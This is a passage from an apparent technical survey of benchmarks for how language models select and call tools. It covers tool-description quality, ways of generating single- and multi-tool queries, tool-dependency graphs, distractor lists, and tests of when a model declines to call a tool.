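The most common defect, which Wang and colleagues report in about 73% of the collection, is a generic tool name, such as read_file, that many servers share. This causes problems only when a user connects two servers that use the same name. Wrong parameter meanings are more serious, because a model that relies on the description will make a faulty call. The defects were detected by gpt-4o-mini, so the counts also include its mistakes.

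For the last column, Wang and colleagues took ten types of server and wrote versions of each server's description that were good or poor under one heading, without changing the code. They measured how often gpt-4o-mini chose the server for 100 queries, which ranged from "Read file." to a request with a full file path and a reason. A clear account of the tool's function helped most with the briefest queries (14.2 points). Completeness helped by 3.6 points with those queries and by 8.3 points with the most detailed ones.

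The result for accuracy is odd because the model can't see the code, so it can't check whether a description is accurate. Its preference for the accurate versions must come from something visible in the text, perhaps more precise wording about parameters. A precise but false description might do just as well. The experiment therefore shows which descriptions a model prefers, but not whether they lead to better calls.

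Even a description that matches the API documentation may leave out important limits of the service. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to scientific databases. On ToolUniverse, a small program called a wrapper presents a database's API to the agent as a tool. The researchers define a silent failure as a tool call that appears to succeed but returns an incomplete or altered result without warning the agent.

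Researchers used AI agents to compare documentation, websites, APIs and wrappers and to test suspected failures. Two of them then checked 198 test cases on 15 databases by hand and confirmed 91 failures. Of these, 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper. Missing data was the most common problem.

ClinVar, for example, is an archive of genetic variants and their links to disease. Its API marks which submissions count toward a variant's overall classification, but the wrapper drops this mark, so an agent can't tell which ones do. The API for EMDB, an archive of electron microscopy data, caps the number of results, and the agent presented the capped list as complete. A good description would warn the agent about both problems. Singh and colleagues tested only suspected failures, so their figures don't show how often ordinary calls fail this way.

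### Do clean descriptions make a benchmark easier?

If clean synthetic text is easier to work with than published text, scores on a synthetic benchmark will be too high. Xiong and colleagues measured part of this effect on 212 ToolBench tasks whose tools all still worked. They ran nine models with the completed documentation, then with the parameter descriptions removed, with the descriptions of what each API does removed, and with all descriptions removed.

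Without any descriptions, the models' task completion rates fell by 2.5 to 6.3 percentage points. GPT-4o fell least, from 64.9% to 62.4%, or about five tasks, and InternLM2.5-7B fell most, from 55.6% to 49.3%. For eight of the nine models, removing the parameter descriptions lowered the rate more than removing the description of what the API does. GPT-3.5-Turbo dropped from third place with full documentation to fifth with none.

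These losses are small for models that had no descriptions. The models could still read the names of tools and parameters, try a call, and learn from the error. The short candidate lists in ToolBench probably helped too, which agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that rewriting hardly matters on a short fixed list.

Xiong and colleagues tested only missing text, but wrong parameter meanings were among the most common defects in MCP descriptions. A false parameter description steers a model toward the wrong call instead of leaving it to guess.

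Clean tool descriptions probably make benchmarks a few points easier when the tool list is short. The effect seems larger on multi-tool tasks, where Guo and colleagues' rewrites raised scores by 8 to 11 points. If so, a synthetic benchmark will also show too small a gap between single-tool and multi-tool tasks. None of these groups compared clean descriptions with developers' faulty ones on multi-tool tasks where equivalent tools also count as correct. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain comes from the model understanding the tools better and how much from steering it toward the labeled tool.

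### A checklist and an example

The evidence suggests the following checks for anyone who writes descriptions for a benchmark:

- State what the tool does and what it returns, in plain words and under a descriptive name.
- State when to use the tool, and when a similar tool on the list is the right one.
- Include its limits, such as the places, dates or number of results it covers, and what it returns when it fails.
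- Give the meaning, format and accepted values of every parameter.
- Run the tool, including with bad inputs, and remove every claim that the results don't support.
- Record which person or model wrote each text, and test a sample of tools with texts from a second writer.
- Keep the developers' original texts and report scores for both versions.
- If two tools still fit the same query after a rewrite, change the label to accept both.

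The description of ToolE's WeatherTool shows what such a rewrite involves. The original is a single sentence:

> Provide you with the latest weather information.

ToolE's WeatherTool isn't a working service, so the details below belong to an imagined one:

> Returns current weather and daily forecasts for up to seven days ahead, for any city. Use it for questions about temperature, rain or wind. It has no past weather or air-quality data; for air quality, use the air-quality tool. Enter the city with its country ("Oslo, Norway") and the date as year-month-day. If no city matches, it returns an empty list.

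A benchmark builder can check the seven-day limit by requesting the eighth day, and the description's last sentence by entering a misspelled city. The new text also changes which answers are correct. The question about rain in Oslo tomorrow should now clearly go to this tool. A model could reasonably have sent a question about last winter's rainfall to the old WeatherTool, but the label for that question is now the empty answer unless another tool on the list covers past weather.

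## Writing single-tool and multi-tool queries

Once a research group has its tools and their descriptions, it needs queries that require them. Single-tool and multi-tool procedures differ most at this stage. For a single-tool query, the group shows a language model one tool's description and asks it what a user of that tool might say. For a multi-tool query, the group must first find tools that fit together in one request, and the query must require all of them.

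### From one description to a query

Huang and colleagues generated MetaTool's single-tool queries with four styles of prompt, using all four for each of the 390 plugins they had collected.

| Style | What the prompt asks for | Example | Queries generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Varied user messages, some phrased as orders and some as requests | "Draw a state diagram for a vending machine." | 11,700 |
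| Emotional | Five messages in each of four moods: happy, excited, angry and depressed | "I'm feeling really down today, can you summarize this YouTube video for me?" | 7,800 |
| Keyword | One message for each of five keywords that ChatGPT first picks for the plugin | "What are the trending topics on Twitter in Japan?" | 1,950 |
| Detailed | Messages with as much detail as possible | A request for malls in Singapore that lists the brands, food and experiences they should offer | 7,800 |

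GPT-4 wrote some of the direct queries and ChatGPT wrote the rest. The researchers added the keyword style because the direct prompt sometimes missed specifics, such as whether a tool works in only one region.

The four styles produced 75 queries per plugin, or 29,250 in total. The researchers then checked them by hand, keeping one of any near-repeats in a batch and removing simple calculations, which a model can do without a tool. They also deleted every query that contained the tool's name, because the name appears on the list the model chooses from. This left 20,630 queries, or 71%.

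The label needs no separate work in this procedure, since it is the tool whose description went into the prompt.

Qin and colleagues follow the same pattern for ToolBench with a more demanding prompt. They give ChatGPT the documentation of one tool with all its APIs, plus three example sets written by people, and ask for ten queries of at least thirty words, each using two to five of the APIs. ChatGPT must avoid naming the APIs and must invent every input the APIs need, such as an exact street address or a company name. It also lists the APIs that each query requires, and this list becomes the label. They discard queries whose lists include APIs that weren't in the prompt, which leaves 87,413 single-tool queries.

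Real users often leave out details that a tool needs as input. ToolBench's prompt calls for queries that include every input, so they seldom test whether a model detects missing information and requests it.

### What the wording gives away

A query that leaves out the tool's name can still repeat other words from its description. Two of MetaTool's prompts, the emotional and the detailed one, include the rule "The sentence should contain description information." The description of a plugin called Now mentions Google Trends and adds, "In Japan, you can also get Twitter trends and search Twitter keywords." ChatGPT very probably wrote the keyword query in the table above from this text. The query repeats "Twitter" and "Japan," and this plugin may be the only one on a list of ten tools whose description contains either word.

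A query that a model writes from a tool's description also stays within limits that a user wouldn't know about, so it nearly always asks for something the tool can do. A user in Brazil would ask about Brazil without knowing whether the tool covers it, and the correct answer might then be that no tool on the list can help.

Queries seem to copy little of their wording directly from tool documentation. Shi and colleagues compared queries with the documentation of their labeled tools using ROUGE-L, which scores two texts from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. The average was 0.06 across their 34 pooled datasets, compared with 0.34 for MS MARCO, a standard search benchmark, and 0.11 for HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions. Part of the difference is probably due to the parameter names and formatting that fill tool documentation, which users wouldn't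 type.

Qin and colleagues tested BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, on ToolBench's collection of over 16,000 APIs. Its average ranking score (NDCG@5, for the top five results) was 17.0 out of 100, compared with 84.9 for a retriever they had trained on ToolBench's own queries.

Part of the retriever's high score may come from a less obvious leak, because a trained model can learn how ChatGPT tends to phrase requests for each tool. *STUN-Bench* (2026) supports this with a test of a retriever trained on ToolBench's queries. On separate queries whose correct tools it had not seen in training, the retriever found 0.5% of those tools from their descriptions, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The test changed both the queries and the tools, so it doesn't show how much of the failure comes from wording.

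Several groups have tried to make generated queries less uniform. *HumanMCP* (Laddha, Changbencharoen and colleagues, 2026) contains queries for about 2,800 tools on 308 MCP servers, based on five imagined types of user: a novice who describes a problem in simple terms, someone who knows the goal but not how to reach it, someone who knows the kind of tool, someone who describes the exact function without naming the tool, and an expert who names the tool. GPT-4o-mini wrote each query, and GPT-4o checked whether it suited the tool, fitted the type of user and sounded natural. GPT-4o-mini could retry a failed query up to twice.

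The wording of the queries still often reveals the right tool. BM25 ranked the right tool in the top ten of 2,000 for 61% of these queries, compared with 0.5% expected by chance. This is partly because the expert queries name the tool, and Huang and colleagues' checks would have excluded such queries. The researchers also note that their queries are cleaner than real ones, with few typos, fragments or mixtures of languages, and that they reflect the tendencies of OpenAI's models.

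A research group can reduce the leak by writing queries from one description and showing the tested model another. MetaTool does this by accident for merged tools, because their single-tool queries were written before the descriptions that the tested model sees. The researchers generated the multi-tool queries from those newer descriptions, which probably makes these queries somewhat easier to match to their tools.

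### Finding tools that belong together

A multi-tool query should involve tools that someone might plausibly use together. MetaTool's 195 tools form 18,915 possible pairs, but few of them make sense. Huang and colleagues cite a fortune-telling tool and a currency exchange tool as a pair that doesn't. They therefore wrote multi-tool queries using only the 15 tools that had replaced the most plugins, which they treated as the most popular.

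For each pair of tools, a model received both names and descriptions and had to write five queries that needed both. The prompt specified a mix of parallel and sequential use and prohibited naming either tool. People then checked that the combination was reasonable and that each query matched the descriptions.

Fifteen tools form 105 pairs, so five queries per pair should give 525. However, the paper's statistics list 1,624 generated queries, of which 497 passed the checks, with no explanation of why the total exceeds 525. This makes it unclear how often the method produces usable queries. If the model wrote 1,624 queries, the checkers rejected 69% of them, compared with 29% of the single-tool queries. If it wrote 525, they rejected only 5%.

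The finished dataset has 42 times as many single-tool queries as multi-tool ones. The paper gives the total as 21,127 queries, though one passage gives 20,881. The single-tool queries cover every tool in the collection, and the multi-tool queries cover only 15. For most single-tool tests, the researchers used five queries per tool, or 975 in total. For the multi-tool tests, they used all 497 queries.

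The number of plugins that a tool replaced shows how many developers built something similar, but not whether people want to use it with another tool. One of the 105 pairs, for example, is JobTool and MusicTool. A model can easily write a parallel query for this pair by joining two unrelated requests with "and." A sequential query, in which the music depends on the result of the job search, is harder to invent. Huang and colleagues don't count the two kinds separately, so a score on the 497 queries could mostly reflect parallel use.

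Qin and colleagues faced the same problem on a larger scale, since tools sampled at random from RapidAPI were often unrelated. The marketplace sorts its tools into 49 broad categories, such as sports or finance, and more than 500 narrower collections. They picked two to five tools from the same category or collection and at most three APIs from each tool, then asked ChatGPT for queries that combined them. This gave 84,815 queries from categories and 25,251 from collections, so multi-tool queries make up 56% of ToolBench's instructions, compared with 2% of MetaTool's.

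ChatGPT then tried to solve all the instructions by calling the real APIs, and the researchers kept the 126,486 it solved, with their solutions, as training data. This removed many faulty instructions, but probably also many sound ones that were too hard for ChatGPT.

Two tools sampled from the same category, such as weather, are more likely to be substitutes than to complement each other, and a query written for both may need only one. The prompt forbids single-tool queries, so ChatGPT has to write in a use for the second.

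In the prompt's example of such a reason, someone wants to name a newborn cat after the basketball player Kobe Bryant and hold a party. The query asks for cat facts, NBA news and a hotel in downtown Houston. The story connects the three requests, but no tool needs another's output, so this is parallel use.

The examples that people wrote for ChatGPT to imitate have the same structure. One asks for motivational quotes and for news about team-building events. Another asks for local hotels among other things, although none of the four tools available for it covers hotels. (A later section gives measured error rates for generated queries.)

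By contrast, the single-tool examples include calls that depend on earlier ones. In one, a user who wants some words turned into ASCII art (pictures made of text characters) asks for a list of the available styles and then for art in those styles, so the second API needs a value from the first. APIs of one tool often come from the same developer, who designed them to work together. As a result, some of ToolBench's single-tool queries may require more sequential reasoning than many of its multi-tool queries.

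### Starting from the question

Huang, Qin and their colleagues start with tools and look for a query that fits. Ye and colleagues argue that this can't ensure that the tools depend on each other, so for ToolHop they started with the queries. They took 995 questions from MoreHopQA, a dataset of questions that break down into at least three smaller ones with known answers, and built tools to match.

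GPT-4o helped with all three steps. It first designed a tool for every smaller question. It then added features and optional inputs to make each tool more realistic, which raised the average number of parameters from 3.49 to 5.91. Finally, it wrote code for each tool, which had to return the known answer when given the smaller question's inputs. This produced 3,912 tools that run on the researchers' own computers.

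ToolHop contains exactly as many tools as its 995 questions need in total, so each tool serves one question. As Ye and colleagues define the task, the model receives only the tools in the chain for the question it is answering. ToolHop therefore hardly tests tool selection. Its difficulty lies in calling the tools in the right order and passing the right values between them.

Fourteen models, all from 2024 or earlier, attempted the questions with and without tools. GPT-4o did best among models using their built-in function calling, answering 49.0% of questions correctly when it had to use tools and 23.1% without them. The average across all models rose from 19.8% without tools to 32.1% with them.

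A model can go wrong when it makes calls in parallel even though one needs the result of another. One question asks the model to find the birth year of the man who ran an experiment called Operation Light House with the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, reverse its digits and subtract 3. Qwen2.5-32B made all its calls at once, before it knew who the man was, so it used von Braun's birth year, 1912, and answered 2188. This model made parallel calls on 75% of the questions and got 25.0% right. The larger Qwen2.5-72B made parallel calls on 3.8% and got 45.4% right, though its size probably explains some of the difference in accuracy.

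ToolHop's design guarantees that each step needs the previous answer, but a model may be able to get that answer without the tool. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 36.1% of the questions without tools. Asked for the time zone where the person who first submitted the Equal Rights Amendment was born, it recalled that this was Alice Paul, who was born in New Jersey, and worked out the time zone from there.

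Scores also depend on the prompting format. Llama3.1-70B scored 12.8% with its built-in function calling when it was free to choose whether to use tools. With ReAct prompts it scored 57.8%, the best result of any model in any format. Ye and colleagues attribute much of Llama's difficulty with function calling to its inability to write out its reasoning and call a tool in the same message.

The simulated tools are also narrow. One published example, a tool that finds album release dates, has only one album in its database, U2's *Boy*, and looks it up by exact title. A sensible call that words the title slightly differently may find nothing, though a real music service would be more likely to handle it.

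### Starting from a map of the tools

To test existing tools rather than build new ones for every question, researchers can draw a tool graph, in which an arrow from tool A to tool B means that B can follow A, usually because B can use what A returns. They then pick tools connected by arrows and ask a model to write a request that uses them. In an early pilot for *Firefly* (2026), a system that generates training data, researchers let a model explore tools at random, without a graph. Almost every task was a single lookup, because no call produced anything the next one could use.

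Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniToolBench*, a different group from the one that rewrote tool descriptions, automated the drawing of the graph. They gave a language model two tools at a time, with their inputs and outputs, and asked whether an arrow should run from the first to the second. Rather than take the model's answer, they used its internal scores for the words "yes" and "no," here a and b:

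p = e^(a/T) / (e^(a/T) + e^(b/T))

Raising the constant T brings the probabilities closer together. If a = 2 and b = 1, then p is 0.73 when T = 1 and 0.62 when T = 2. The researchers drew an arrow whenever p passed a threshold. To choose sets of tools, they started from each tool and followed the arrows step by step, keeping only the few paths with the highest total probability. A model then wrote a request for each set and the steps to carry it out, and a further check by a model removed poor matches.

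The researchers compared the method's arrows with existing human-checked graphs. On a set of 40 everyday tools, such as ordering a taxi or sending a text message, 99% of the method's arrows were correct, and it found 98% of those in the human graph. But the human graph has 1,560 arrows, one for each of the 40 × 39 ordered pairs of tools, so a program that drew every possible arrow would score 100% on both measures. The researchers describe these arrows as mostly showing order in time.

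The other two sets are more informative tests because an arrow requires one tool's output to be a type the next tool accepts, such as text or audio. On these sets, 81% and 85% of the method's arrows were correct, and it found 75% and 77% of the arrows people had marked. If it had answered "yes" every time, 44% and 29% of its arrows would have been correct.

The final graph has 13,137 arrows among 197 tools, about a third of all possible ones, which suggests that many of the connections are loose. Two published requests differ in whether one tool needs another's output. In one, a user wants to order a pizza, book a taxi to the same address and send a text message about both. The user supplies the address, the phone number and everything else the calls need, so no call uses another's output. In the other, a user wants the sentiment of a recorded speech, so the agent has to use tools in sequence,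 turning the audio into text before the sentiment tool can analyze it.

Three human experts rated the requests 4.45 out of 5 for naturalness but only 2.12 for complexity, which a language model rated 3.97. *Dynamic Tool Dependency Retrieval for Lightweight Function Calling* (2025) also notes that the everyday tasks in TaskBench, the earlier benchmark that supplied the 40 everyday tools, mostly have plans with unrelated calls.

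All five models that Guo and colleagues tested scored above 98 out of 100 on the everyday tasks, both for choosing tools and for filling in their inputs. On the 197-tool set, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 chose tools about equally well (72.0 and 71.4), but GPT-4.1 scored 72.9 for filling in the inputs and DeepSeek-V3 only 21.2.

Later projects define the arrows more strictly. *EnvFactory* (2026) compares every output parameter of one tool with every input parameter of another and draws an arrow when their meanings are close. A second step adds logical links, because a tool like delete_all_notes has no inputs or outputs and would otherwise be left out of the graph.

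*ParaAgent* (2026) presents a graph of 50,011 tools that separates hard links, where one tool requires a value or state that another produces, from soft links, where one tool is just commonly used before another. Three language models voted on each pair of tools, and a fourth broke ties. Of the 147,503 links they accepted, 43,087 (29%) were hard. If other graphs contain a similar mixture, most of their links don't represent real dependence.

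*FinMCP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of financial tools, uses recorded samples of tool use to build a graph of 65 tools joined by 288 arrows, with no arrows between tools that had run in parallel. Researchers sampled chains of tools from this graph, a model wrote queries for the chains, and Qwen3 carried out the queries on a live server. About 1,000 attempts gave 496 usable multi-tool samples, which experts reviewed together with 183 from real logs. Running the queries takes more work than only writing them, but it shows that the calls can run in sequence.

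The survey *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that agents often fail at long tasks because they misjudge which calls depend on which, even if they can pick each tool correctly. A multi-tool set with few real dependencies between calls can't reveal this failure.

### One example written both ways

Suppose a collection contains two tools. One is described as "Returns the daily forecast for any city," and the other as "Books a table at a restaurant, indoors or outdoors."

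For a single-tool query, a model given the first description might write "What is the forecast for Lisbon on Saturday?", with the weather tool as the label. A checker confirms that the query doesn't name the tool and that no other tool in the collection could answer it, but the word "forecast" comes from the description. A writer who knows only that someone is planning a day out might ask "Do I need an umbrella in Lisbon on Saturday?", which has the same label but shares no words with the description.

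For a multi-tool query, the group first has to decide that weather and restaurants belong together. A model that sees both descriptions might then write a parallel query:

> What is the forecast for Lisbon on Saturday, and can you book a table for two at Casa Azul that evening?

It might also write a sequential one:

> Book a table for two at Casa Azul in Lisbon on Saturday evening, outdoors if it will be dry and indoors if not.

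Both queries have the same label, the set of two tools. A checker can tell them apart by hiding the forecast and trying to write the booking call. This is easy for the first query, unless the restaurant requires a seating choice, but impossible for the second, because the choice between indoors and outdoors depends on the forecast.

A group following ToolHop's method would start with a question that has a fixed answer, such as what the weather was like in Casa Azul's city on the day the restaurant opened. It would then build one tool that finds the city and the date and another that looks up past weather. The question contains neither the city nor the date, so the second tool needs the first tool's output. A question about Saturday's forecast wouldn't work, because the correct answer would keep changing.

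A group using a tool graph might match parameters and draw an arrow from the weather tool to the restaurant tool because the forecast includes a date and the booking needs one. An arrow means that one tool can supply another's input, but whether it has to depends on the wording of the query. In both queries above, the user already gives the date. If the user instead asks for a table "on the first dry evening next week," the date has to come from the forecast.

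## Choosing which tools the model sees

The other tools in the list can make a query harder even when the query, its label and the correct tool's description stay the same. The question "Do I need an umbrella in Lisbon on Saturday?" is easy when the forecast tool is listed with a currency converter and a job search. It is harder when the list also has an archive of past weather and a tool for sea conditions.

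### Four lists from one collection

Huang and colleagues built four kinds of list from MetaTool's 195 tools.

In the similar-tools test, the list holds the correct tool and the tools with the most similar descriptions. The researchers turn each description into an embedding and compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. If the correct tool is TripTool, the list therefore probably includes TripAdviceTool and other travel tools.

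The scenario test imitates an assistant built for a particular kind of user. It uses a hand-picked list of ten tools for each of six groups, such as students, finance staff and older people. It also uses lists of the 5, 10 and 15 tools that had replaced the most plugins. Each tool on a list gets 20 queries.

The no-suitable-tool test leaves out the correct tool and the tools most similar to it, then fills the list at random from the rest. If the similar tools stayed in, one of them might be able to do the job, and "None" would be the wrong label.

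For a query that needs two tools, such as WeatherTool and MusicTool, the list holds both. The researchers exclude the 15 tools most similar to each and fill the remaining places at random. They explain that choosing several tools is already hard and that "we do not want to further increase the difficulty." The two-tool test therefore differs from the similar-tools test both in how many tools are correct and in how similar the wrong tools are to the correct ones, so we can't tell from ChatGPT's higher score on the two-tool test which kind of query is harder.

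### Longer lists and closer tools

The table shows the share of correct choices in the scenario test, for ChatGPT and on average for the eight models, all from 2023.

| List | Tools | ChatGPT | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that replaced the most plugins | 5 | 88.9% | 77.4% |
| Same, extended | 10 | 77.4% | 61.3% |
| Same, extended again | 15 | 75.1% | 57.5% |
| Older people | 10 | 83.8% | 72.3% |
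| House managers | 10 | 82.2% | 68.7% |
| Artists and designers | 10 | 80.0% | 64.5% |
| Finance staff | 10 | 69.7% | 57.8% |
| Software engineers | 10 | 76.7% | 47.8% |
| Students | 10 | 66.7% | 46.4% |

Accuracy falls as the list grows from 5 to 15 tools, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the models handle long texts badly. However, each added tool brings its own 20 queries, so the queries change too. ChatGPT's accuracy would have dropped from 88.9% to 77.4% if it had done as well as before on the queries for the first five tools but got only 66% right on those for the five new ones.

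The new tools may well be harder. They include ResearchFinder and ResearchHelper, which seem to do similar jobs. A model that couldn't tell them apart and picked one at random would get 20 of the 200 queries wrong, a loss of 10 points, which is most of the 16-point average drop. Adding the next five tools lowered the average by only 4 points.

The six lists made for particular users are all the same length, yet their averages differ by up to 26 points, more than the 20-point gap between the 5-tool and 15-tool lists. Huang and colleagues attribute this to models being better in some fields than others. The contents of the lists are another possible cause. The students' list contains both research tools, while the older people's list mostly covers separate tasks such as checking the weather, using maps and booking restaurants. The software engineers' list includes tools called dart and universal,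 names that reveal little about what the tools do.

A test of length alone would keep the same queries and the same close rivals and add only unrelated tools.

### Do models confuse the closest tools?

Huang and colleagues also ranked the wrong choices in the similar-tools test by how close each chosen tool was to the correct one. Depending on the model, 14% to 20% of wrong choices were the closest tool, 34% to 36% were among the closest three, and 44% to 51% were among the closest five. They take this as a sign that models pick tools that resemble the right one.

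But every wrong tool on these lists was a close neighbor of the correct one, so even a model that guessed could produce such figures. The paper doesn't give the length of the lists. If they had ten tools, a random wrong choice would be the closest tool 11% of the time, one of the closest three 33% of the time and one of the closest five 56% of the time. The models' errors would then look much like guesses, apart from a mild preference for the closest tool. With 15 tools, the guessing rates would be 7%, 21% and 36%, and the models' errors would be concentrated among the closest tools more than guessing would explain.

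*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) represented each tool as a vector and compared these vectors with a model's internal state after the model read a request. Models tended to call the wrong tool when the two closest tools were almost equally similar to that state. The gap between the two similarities separated wrong calls from right ones with a score (AUROC) of 0.74 to 0.79 on three models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But much of this separation was an artifact of the data. The researchers had example requests for only some tools, and nearly all the errors occurred on lists where at least two tools had them.

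Neither result establishes how much tools similar to the correct one contribute to errors. The difference between the students' and older people's lists is more suggestive. A direct test would replace the similar tools with unrelated ones while keeping the queries and list length the same.

### When no tool on the list fits

In the no-suitable-tool test, the prompt told models to return "None" if no tool on the list applied. ChatGPT did so for 50.35% of the queries, ChatGLM2 for 6.63%, and the other six models for between 0.9% and 2.81%. People chose correctly 96% of the time. Adding five worked examples to the prompt, two or three of them with the answer "None," raised the rate to 78.49% for ChatGPT and 15.68% for ChatGLM2, but the other six models stayed below 6%.

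Even these low scores may be too high. The researchers recorded "None" whenever an answer contained no tool name they could match, so an invented tool could have counted as a correct refusal. They had also removed the tools most similar to the correct one, which made the task easier. When a request to summarize a video came with tools for unrelated jobs, the models still picked one.

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) sorts a model's response into four types: calling a tool, asking the user for missing information, saying that it can't answer, and answering directly. Every question needs a tool, so a direct answer is always wrong.

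One benchmark tests whether a model can tell when to call a tool, when to ask a follow-up question, and when to admit that it can't answer. Its questions are based on ones that people wrote for the Berkeley leaderboard. To produce the unanswerable questions, a language model read a tool's description and wrote a related question that the tool couldn't answer. For example, a model whose tool searches student records but can't retrieve grades might be asked for the students' grades. To produce the questions that need a follow-up, the language model rewrote an existing question to leave out one of the tool's required inputs. Of the 3,652 test questions, 1,295 require a tool call, 1,062 require a follow-up question, and 1,295 require the model to admit that it can't answer.

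A model that always called a tool would score 35.5%. Open models from 2024 scored between 42.7% and 50.9%, and larger models weren't reliably better: Qwen 2.5 scored 48.9% with 3 billion parameters and 49.2% with 72 billion. On the 258 questions that came with no tools, Llama 3.1 8B preferred a tool call 67% of the time. Ross and colleagues suspect the cause is the training data, which contains few examples of a model declining to use the tools in its prompt. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on questions like those in the benchmark, its score rose from 49.1% to 70.0%, while its score for making correct calls on the Berkeley leaderboard hardly changed.

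Small models from 2025 and 2026 still call tools too often. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B called a tool on 2,163 of the When2Call questions, though only 1,295 needed one, so at least 868 of its calls were wrong. It said only 466 times that it couldn't answer, though this was the right response to another 1,295 questions. Of the six models in that study, Ministral-3-8B made the fewest calls, 1,993, and Gemma-3-1b the most, 3,318.

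Special training helps newer models too. In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's score on When2Call from 69.4% to 80.8%. Without the reward for correctly judging what kind of response a question needed, the trained model reached only 72.5%.

Models do better on requests they can answer without a tool. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) includes 23 such requests, and six larger models handled between 83% and 100% of them correctly. Kimi scored 100% but was the weakest of the six on every other measure of tool calling. A benchmark with only requests that need no tool would have ranked it first, so a benchmark also needs requests that require a tool call.

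When2Call has a 10% weight in the Decision Index, a ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The index scores a model on its confidence as well as its correctness. A wrong answer scores 0 out of 100 if the model was completely certain of it, and 37.5 if the model gave it a probability of one half. This scoring suits cases where no tool fits, because a system can pass an uncertain decision to a person instead of making a doubtful call.

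### Lists that a search builds

A collection of thousands of tools doesn't fit in a prompt, so a retriever has to choose which ones the model sees. The usual method turns every tool description into an embedding in advance. When a query arrives, the retriever embeds it too and returns the tools with the closest embeddings. A second model, called a reranker, may then process the query together with each of these tools and put them in a better order.

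NDCG, the ranking score used in earlier sections, is short for normalized discounted cumulative gain. For the first k results,

DCG@k = Σ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for i = 1 to k

where relᵢ is 1 if the tool in place i is correct and 0 if it isn't. Dividing by the highest DCG that any order could reach gives NDCG, here on a scale of 0 to 100. Suppose a query has two correct tools and the retriever puts them in first and third place. DCG is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, the best possible value is 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, and NDCG is 92. With k = 1, the measure is just the share of queries for which the top result is correct.

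The retriever that Qin and colleagues trained for ToolBench had an NDCG@1 of 84.2 on single-tool queries, 68.2 on queries that combine tools from the same category and 81.7 on those that combine tools from the same collection. Categories are broader than collections, and a query about two loosely related tools may be harder to match to either tool.

These scores don't measure how often the retriever found everything a query needed. A query with four correct APIs gets a perfect score at k = 1 if any of the four is ranked first. Suppose a retriever has a 90% chance of finding each needed tool, independently of the others. The retrieved list is then complete for 90% of queries that need one tool, 81% of those that need two and 73% of those that need three. A model choosing from an incomplete list can't select every tool the query needs.

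High scores on ToolBench also depend on training with ToolBench's own queries. *MagicSelector* (2026), a retrieval system from the phone maker HONOR, starts from Qwen3-Embedding-4B. Training raised that model's NDCG@1 on ToolBench from 21.2 to 83.1, and adding a trained reranker raised it to 85.7. On ToolRet, Shi and colleagues' pooled collection of about 44,000 tools, the same two steps raised NDCG@10 only from 45.5 to 54.2 and then to 59.4.

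A fixed-length list leaves out needed tools for some queries and includes unneeded ones for others. The HONOR team's method cuts the ranked list where the score drops most between two neighboring tools, so scores of 0.92, 0.90, 0.41 and 0.38 would give a list of two. It also considers a cut where the tools' descriptions stop resembling each other, and keeps the longer of the two lists.

Choosing tools is harder when a request has several parts. If a user wants to book a restaurant and text a friend the address, the messaging tool may match the whole request poorly and be left out. The HONOR team therefore also had a model split requests into separate tasks before searching. Adding this step to the trained retriever and reranker raised the ToolRet score by less than half a point and lowered the ToolBench score from 85.7 to 84.2, so the trained system seems to have handled most such requests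 already.

*ToolSearcher* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on StableToolBench, where they had to use a search engine to find the right tools among about 16,000. The table shows their F1 scores on new queries. F1 combines the share of the labeled tools that the model chose with the share of its choices that were labeled.

| Model | Single-tool | Same category | Same collection |
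|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.675 | 0.474 | 0.316 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.645 | 0.550 | 0.410 |

Across all queries, GPT-5.5 chose exactly the labeled tools 33.6% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 36.9%. Some of the misses probably involve tools that would have worked but are missing from the labels, a problem that is worst for queries with several tools. Same-collection queries have the lowest scores here, although Qin and colleagues' retriever put a correct API first for about four in five of them. For these queries, finding one suitable tool seems much easier than finding all the suitable tools.

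Dai and colleagues also restricted each search to one category to make the results more similar. Qwen3-4B's F1 fell from 0.408 to 0.265, and the share of correct tools that appeared in the search results fell from 51.6% to 34.4%. They see the lower F1 as evidence that similar tools are harder to tell apart. But a search in the wrong category can't return the right tool, so much of the loss happened before the model had to distinguish between similar tools.

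### Lists made hard on purpose

Random distractors are often too easy, and close neighbors may be valid answers. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PlanBench-XL*, avoid both problems by writing distractors that look right but have a stated flaw. Their benchmark has 185 working tools for an online shop, and they gave each one five unreliable variants, 925 in all. A variant takes the same inputs as the working tool and promises the same output, under a similar name with an ending such as "V2" or "Pro." Its description admits one of five flaws:

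- The tool is out of service and returns an error.
- It works only under conditions that the task doesn't meet.
- It returns outdated values.
- It returns a value from the wrong field of the database.
- It returns a preview, an estimate or a default instead of the final value.

The model searches for tools by describing the information it has or the information it wants. The retriever returns every working tool that matches, up to 14, then adds unreliable variants of those tools until the list has 30 entries or the variants run out. A search that matches two working tools returns 12 tools, 10 of them unreliable. All 12 seem to do one of two jobs, but only the working tools are correct, so the label is still clear.

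Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 77.1% of the 327 tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 51.9%. The unreliable variants probably caused few of the failures directly, since only 0.3% of Gemini's calls and 1.9% of GPT-5.4's used a value from one of them. Each task also requires at least five calls that build on each other, so these scores measure much more than how well a model reads a list.

In a second test, the researchers replaced some of the tools that a task needed, always leaving at least one way to finish it. A replacement could return an error, do a related but different job, or return nonsense without warning, such as "tuna" as the status of a refund. The nonsense lowered accuracy most for every model tested. When only the longest route to the answer still worked, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 11.4%.

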